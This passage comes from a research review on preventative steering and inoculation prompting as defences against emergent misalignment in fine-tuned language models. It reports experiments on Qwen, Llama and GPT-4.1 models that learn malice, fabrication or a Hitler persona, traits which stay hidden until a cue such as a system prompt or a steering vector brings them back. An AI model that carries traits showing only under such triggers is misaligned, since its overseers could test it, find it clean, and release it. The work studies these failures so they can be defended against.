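The gradient check also worked well on Qwen3-4B, a model that Grant and colleagues had not used to develop it. They used a slightly different measure there, averaging the gradient over tokens before taking its cosine with the vector. For the pirate-speech vector, the cosine went from 0.1947 without steering to −0.1406 at a coefficient of 3. Training with that coefficient cut pirate speech from 95.2 to 2.5, while a coefficient of 1.5 left it at 73.4 and a random vector left it at 89.2. Researchers relying on the usual steering test would have rejected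 the pirate-speech vector, because steering the original model with it had produced almost no pirate speech.

Along the hallucination vector, the cosine was negative without steering and stayed negative at every coefficient up to 12. There was no push towards the trait for steering to reverse, and steering barely lowered the hallucination score. The explanation predicts this result if protection requires the cosine to change sign, but it is hard to see why it should. If a push away from the trait protects the model, a push that is negative from the start should also help, yet training on these data without steering produced about as much hallucination as a model can show. It is more likely that the vector misses whatever the model learns when it learns to fabricate.

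### Very large coefficients

In the one-number example, a larger coefficient always makes the trait level more negative and has no other effect. A real model can compensate for the vector only up to a limit. Grant and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with coefficients of 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000, using an earlier version of the malice vector. In every case malice was at most 0.3 and coherence was 0.

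| Coefficient | Final position along the malice direction |
|---|---|
| 2 | −30.2 |
| 100 | −862.0 |
| 500 | −982.0 |
| 1,000 | −556.1 |
| 5,000 | +32.3 |

The original model's position was −22.8. When the vector's size increased from 100 to 500, the weights shifted the activations only about a seventh further. By then the activations were far outside the range the later layers could use. At 5,000, the position fluctuated widely during training and ended up shifted in the wrong direction from its starting value.

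A coefficient of 100 causes the same failure as three passes of forced attenuation, but in a different way. At a coefficient of 2, the weights move until the push is nearly gone, and the model remains fluent. At 100, the weights would have to move so far that the model breaks before they get there.

### Where the reversal and the protection come apart

Across models, a stronger reversal doesn't mean better protection, which suggests that push-back isn't the whole explanation. Undefended training on the malicious data gave all four models scores between 90 and 93, so the final scores below are comparable.

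| Model and defence | Cosine, undefended | Cosine, defended | Malice after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, vector at 2 | 0.0122 | −0.0214 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, vector at 2 | 0.0186 | −0.0233 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, vector at 3 | 0.0112 | −0.0248 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, vector at 9 | 0.0112 | −0.0273 | 22.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, vector at 6 | 0.0034 | −0.0646 | 55.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, vector at 9 | 0.0034 | −0.0598 | 23.1 |
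| Llama-3.1-8B, one prompt | 0.0034 | −0.0063 | 0.9 |

The steered runs at the standard settings fall in almost the opposite order to what this explanation predicts, with the smallest reversal giving the best protection. The single prompt on Llama barely reversed the signal but protected nearly completely, so prompts must work largely in some other way.

Some of the mismatch may come from using the cosine as the measure. On Llama, raising the coefficient from 6 to 9 made the cosine slightly less negative but the protection much better. The total push is the slope of the loss curve, which steepened from an average of 0.6 per unit of coefficient between 0 and 6 to 1.2 between 6 and 9. The push probably grew while the cosine moved closer to zero, because the gradient as a whole got longer. The slope can't be used to compare models, whose vectors differ in length and effect, but within one model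 it might track protection better than the cosine does.

Training can push back against the vector even when the loss is lower than with no vector, which weakens one piece of evidence for pressure relief. That evidence comes from Qwen3-4B, where a coefficient of 2 prevents more than half of the malice and keeps the loss below its no-vector value. But the signal along the vector changes sign at a coefficient of about 0.75, so by 2 the loss is already rising with the coefficient and training is pushing back.

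Spanish is an exception in the opposite direction. At the standard coefficient of 2, the Spanish vector blocked the trait completely, though the cosine was slightly positive, at 0.0015. The cosine was −0.0923 at a coefficient of 1.5 and −0.0534 at 3. The loss along this vector rises steeply and then briefly levels off between about 1.75 and 2.1, a range that includes the standard coefficient. The positive cosine therefore seems to result from where it was measured, and developers can avoid this problem by checking several coefficients. Push-back can also explain why steering reduced sycophancy even though the undefended signal was already slightly negative, because a vector can create a push away from a trait without having to reverse an existing push toward it.

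Hallucination on Qwen2.5-7B is much harder to reconcile with this explanation. The vector turned the signal negative at a coefficient of about 1.1, and at 9 it had shifted the cosine by 0.0526, more than the malice vector's shift of 0.0336 at 2. Training pushed back hard, but the model still learned to fabricate, with a hallucination score of 86.0 after training.

The push against the hallucination vector may have made the model refuse more harmful requests rather than hallucinate less. In the audit by Tang and colleagues, the vector affected these refusals far more than it affected hallucination. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a coefficient of 3 cut the success rate of HarmBench attacks from 91.2% to 6.3%. The vector probably includes a general readiness to answer, since the ordinary answers it contrasts with often admit ignorance or decline. Pushing the weights away from it could therefore restore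 refusals without making the model invent fewer facts. This is a guess, but it would explain why the push-back was large yet did little to reduce hallucination.

Even the effect on refusals was uneven. On Llama, the attack success rate fell to a low of 14.5% at a coefficient of 2.25, then rose to 22.0% at 3. On the two Qwen models, HarmBench attacks almost stopped working, but the models still complied with roughly 25% to 43% of the unsafe requests in XSTest. A steady push along one direction doesn't produce a steady change in behaviour, and a developer who relies on the gradient check still has to train the model and test it.

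## Third explanation: the trait becomes tied to the vector's presence

Pressure relief and push-back both leave the weights with less of the trait. A third, more worrying explanation is that the model may learn the trait but show it only when the vector is present or when something else affects its activations in a similar way. If so, the model would pass its tests after the developer removes the vector but still have the trait.

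Models can learn traits this way. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the user complained of being bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. They use "conditional misalignment" to mean broad misbehaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a cue from the training data.

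In preventative steering the cue would be the vector, which users can't type into a prompt. This limits the danger, but instructions to be malicious shift the activations in roughly the direction of the malice vector, so some wording might still recreate part of the cue.

### Why any constant cue should protect

The one-number example of preventative steering can include this kind of learning. Let $a$ be the part of the trait that the model always shows, and $c$ a part that it shows only when the vector is present. The data still fit best at a total of 1, so the loss is

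$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(a + c + s - 1)^2$$

Both parts get the same push at every step. If $c$ learns $k$ times as fast as $a$, and both start at 0, training ends at

$$a = \frac{1-s}{1+k}, \qquad c = \frac{k(1-s)}{1+k}$$

A random vector supplies none of the trait, so $s = 0$, but it can still act as a cue. If $k = 1$, the finished model shows half the trait without the vector and all of it with the vector. If $k = 9$, it shows only a tenth without the vector. Adding any constant vector would then look like a good defence, whatever its direction.

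The formulas also suggest that a weak vector, or one for the wrong trait, leaves more of the trait hidden than a strong vector for the right trait. At $s = 1$ the vector supplies the whole trait, so both parts are zero and nothing is hidden. Above 1, $c$ is negative, so the learning tied to the vector also points away from the trait. A real model could still have hidden malice at a high coefficient, since it can learn the trait in directions that the vector doesn't supply.

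### Random vectors and vectors for other traits

Grant and colleagues tested the prediction by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the openly malicious data. They replaced the malice vector with a random vector, and then with the sycophancy vector, each rescaled to the malice vector's length. The resulting models showed 98% of the malice that undefended training produces with the random vector and 95% with the sycophancy vector, compared with 36% with the malice vector.

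The malice score isn't proportional to $a$, because it flattens out near 100. If it were, these results would imply that $k$ is about 0.02 for the random vector and 0.05 for the sycophancy vector. Even so, the model evidently learned very little that depended on either vector.

Prompts gave a similar result, except for those that asked for sycophancy. Single prompts that stated a random fact left 97% of the malice in place on average, and neutral instructions left 95%. The sycophancy prompts left 66%, but malice scores for individual prompts ranged from 12.1 to 84.0. Some of these prompts were evidently good cues, or had enough in common with malice to supply part of it.

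*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* reports that fixed, arbitrary training prompts can stop a trait from appearing in contexts without those prompts. Grant and colleagues looked for this effect by varying which tokens counted towards the loss, the number of prompts, the length of training and other training settings. Neutral and random-fact prompts never removed more than 8% of the malice. They did slow the learning of capital letters, in one case to 72% of the undefended level after one pass through the data, but by the third pass the level was at least 94%. Testing a model after brief training could therefore make an arbitrary prompt look more protective than it is.

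These controls rule out the simplest version of the explanation, in which any constant signal will do, but not a version in which the signal must already be related to the trait. The malice vector already pushes the model toward cruelty, so the model may learn "be cruel when this is present" much more easily for that vector than for a random one. In the formulas, $k$ would be large for the malice vector and small for the others.

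Two earlier results are evidence against that version explaining most of the protection. A cue only has to be present to work, so subtracting the malice vector should make about as good a cue as adding it. But when Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a misalignment direction during training, misalignment doubled. Association also doesn't clearly explain why steering makes an already malicious model milder, because that model fits the malicious data without a cue, and tying its malice to one would improve the fit very little.

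### What a different system prompt reveals

Grant and colleagues found that the malice remaining after steering depends on context. They trained all their models with the system prompt "You are an LLM chatbot." and used it in the main tests. They then repeated the tests with Qwen's default system prompt, which describes the model as a helpful assistant made by Alibaba Cloud.

| Training | Malice, training system prompt | Malice, Qwen's default |
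|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Random vector | about 90 | about 85 |
| Malice vector, coefficient 2 | 33.3 | 4.8 |
| Three malice prompts in rotation | 31.6 | 1.2 |

A few neutral words at the start of the conversation removed 86% of the steered model's remaining malice and only 7% of the undefended model's.

Part of the difference could come from the scale, because the same change in a model's tendencies moves a score near the top less than a score in the middle. Treating the scores as probabilities and comparing odds roughly corrects for this. The new system prompt cut the odds of malice by a factor of about 2 in the undefended model (from 11 to 1 to about 6 to 1) and about 10 in the steered model. So even after this correction, the steered model's malice seems more closely tied to the training context.

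The vector was absent in both tests, so this isn't direct evidence that the trait depends on the vector. The model instead tied its malice to the system prompt, which never changed during training. It's plausible that steering mostly blocks the general trait, and that the malice that gets past it is a narrower habit attached to that prompt. Not every vector produces this dependence, since the model trained with the random vector changed no more than the undefended one.

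This means the measured effect of steering depends on the system prompt used in testing. Steering at a coefficient of 2 prevents 64% of the malice with the training system prompt and about 94% with Qwen's default prompt. The lower figure is more relevant to a company that trains and deploys with the same system prompt, as is common. A researcher who changed the prompt between training and testing would get the higher figure and might overestimate steering's effect. The same change can make a weak defence look strong. The models trained with sycophancy prompts, which had kept 66% of the malice on average, lost another 51.1 points under the default prompt.

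Stronger steering largely avoids the ambiguity because it leaves little malice that a new prompt could mask, but it also blocks more of the model's other learning.

### Putting the cue back

The most direct test is to add the vector back to the finished model and check whether training has changed the model's behaviour more with the vector than without it. The trait's return alone would not support this explanation, because some return is inevitable whichever explanation is right. Training fits the model to malicious answers while the vector is present, and even the original model becomes malicious when researchers add the vector.

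Write $T$ for the trait score, with the model and the test condition in brackets. The hidden part of the trait is then

$$\big[T(\text{trained}, v) - T(\text{original}, v)\big] - \big[T(\text{trained}, 0) - T(\text{original}, 0)\big]$$

where $v$ means that the vector is present and 0 that it is absent. In the example this equals $c$. Under pure pressure relief or pure push-back it is zero, since either would change the model by the same amount in both conditions. Real scores stop at 0 and 100, so the formula works only at doses where the scores have room to move.

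The fellowship project that compared steering with prompting in four settings also tested the models with the inoculation prompt restored. The steered models then showed less of the unwanted trait than the inoculated ones in the language, sycophancy and wrong-trivia settings, and about the same amount after training on examples of cheating.

That comparison favours steering because its cue is the inoculation prompt, which the inoculated models had seen in every training example and the steered models had never seen. There was also little misalignment to find after training on the cheating data. With the prompt restored, the inoculated model was less misaligned than a model trained with no defence.

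In the two emergent-misalignment settings, the project also tested cues related to steering by adding the malice vector back to the finished models. The steered models again showed little misalignment. In the trivia setting, however, the vector also had little effect on the original model and the undefended one. Since it barely brought out misalignment even in the undefended model, which has it, the steered model's low score there is almost no evidence about whether it has hidden misalignment.

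In a third, more informative test, the researchers gave the models the system prompts they had used to build the malice vector, which are the closest thing in words to the vector itself. On average, the steered models were less misaligned under these prompts than the inoculated ones. In the trivia setting, the inoculation prompt had asked for wrong answers, not malice, so these prompts were closer to the steering vector than to the inoculation prompt, yet the steered models still did better. This is only mild evidence, because the test used the standard eight questions and models with very little misalignment to begin with.

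A critic of the project also objected that nearly all the restored prompts openly ask for the trait, so a model might misbehave because it is following instructions rather than from a hidden habit. The critic added that fine-tuning can change how readily a model follows instructions or refuses harmful ones, which would alter its score under a malicious prompt for reasons unrelated to the cue. The harder question is whether innocent prompts can bring the trait out.

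### What happens after inoculation prompting

Innocent prompts can bring out the trait in models trained with inoculation prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The inoculation worked in ordinary tests, but the models gave misaligned answers when a new system prompt described them as truth-seeking, or as direct and honest. The same prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

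A hidden trait can even be stronger than the one the developer set out to prevent. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When a prompt used the same answer format as the 90 questions, models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to nearly zero in most runs, but putting the instruction back in the prompt raised it to nearly 100%. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also revived the persona, as did some prompts that shared only a few words with the original. The results varied a lot between random seeds, and far fewer prompts triggered the persona after training with a second inoculation prompt.

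Training on text that the model wrote itself reduces the problem. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt asking for wrong answers. Restoring the prompt produced 21.6% misaligned answers when another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the second case, harmless variants of the prompt no longer had any effect.

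*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that inoculation cut emergent misalignment in three models with 6.9 billion weights from around 7% to 0.3% or less, and that some of this protection remained when the prompt was present at test time. Prompts that elicited the trait also protected better than placebo prompts. Hiding the trait therefore seems to be only one effect of inoculation.

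Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, found that a prompt's wording is a mediocre predictor of whether it will trigger the trait, and that the activations it produces are a better one. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on five kinds of narrow bad advice, always with the instruction to be a malicious, evil assistant. With no system prompt, 1.2% of the 7B model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 48.1% when the training instruction was restored.

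They then tried many other system prompts. For each one, they took the cosine similarity between the model's activation at the last token before its answer and the average activation at the same point in the training examples. They compared this with a standard measure of how similar the prompt's text was to the inoculation prompt. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with how strongly the prompts revived the behaviour, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly.

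| Behaviour and model | Similar activations | Similar text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Neither Dubiński and colleagues nor Kwon and colleagues tested preventative steering, and the activation result is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the similarity causes the behaviour. A steered model trains with the malice vector added to its activations. If the result carries over to steering, the dangerous prompts would be those that move the activations to the same region, even if they don't mention malice.

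Research on a method closely related to steering offers a contrary argument. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small LoRA adapter on the unwanted trait alone, froze it, attached it while a second adapter learned the real task, then discarded the first. They reasoned that a cue can't act as a trigger if it no longer exists in the deployed model. To check, they gave the finished models system prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, reused its keywords, or evoked the subject of the training data. Models trained with inoculation prompts often showed the unwanted trait under these prompts, but models trained with the basic version of the adapter showed no new triggers in any of the three settings.

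Riché and colleagues extended these tests to preventative steering and report similar conclusions, though they don't give separate results for steered models in their main text. The reasoning about a discarded cue also applies to a discarded vector, but it is weaker than it sounds because prompts can produce a similar activation shift. Two variants of the adapter that switch on and off depending on the text still left some triggers, even though these adapters are absent from the deployed model.

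Riché and colleagues' control results agree with those from steering. A frozen adapter with random weights gave no more protection than having no defence, and an adapter for an unrelated trait gave some protection but much less than the matching adapter. The unrelated adapter also reduced the *desired* trait, which they take as a possible sign that the model had tied both traits to the adapter's presence.

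### An experiment on steered models

An experiment could settle most of this by fine-tuning copies of one model on the same malicious data under five conditions: no defense, the malice vector at a coefficient of 1, the malice vector at a coefficient of 2, a random vector, and a fixed inoculation prompt. The low coefficient matters because, in the example, it leaves the most trait to hide. Half of the runs should use one system prompt throughout and half should vary it between examples, to separate dependence on the vector from dependence on the system prompt. Runs on Qwen2.5-7B are short, so using several random seeds is practical.

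The first test would add the malice vector at gradually increasing strengths to both the original model and the trained ones, and record the strength at which each becomes malicious. If steering has hidden the trait, the steered model should become malicious at a lower strength than the original. If training has taught the model to counteract the vector, it should need a higher one. Nadaf used a similar measure on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct models whose weights he had edited after fine-tuning to remove their misalignment. In the clearest case, misalignment came back at the same strength as in the unedited model, so the edit had removed nothing important.

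This needs a vector that elicits the trait well, which the fellowship project lacked. Nadaf's directions would work for emergent misalignment. Adding them to a model with no fine-tuning raised misalignment steadily as the steering strength increased, up to 45.4%, while a random vector of the same length had no effect.

The second test would look for innocent triggers. Researchers could apply Riché and colleagues' prompt categories to the instructions that built the vector, so that "You are not an evil assistant." would be one of the negated prompts. They could add a broad set of unrelated prompts and rank all the prompts by Kwon and colleagues' measure, using the average activation of the training examples with the vector added. The test should use the 48 questions that Betley and colleagues fixed in advance rather than the usual eight.

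If the top-ranked prompts made the steered model malicious but not the original model, the trait would be conditional, and a clean score on ordinary questions would be a poor reason to release the steered model. If they made the inoculated model malicious again but had no effect on the steered one, that would be the best available argument for using a vector instead of a prompt.
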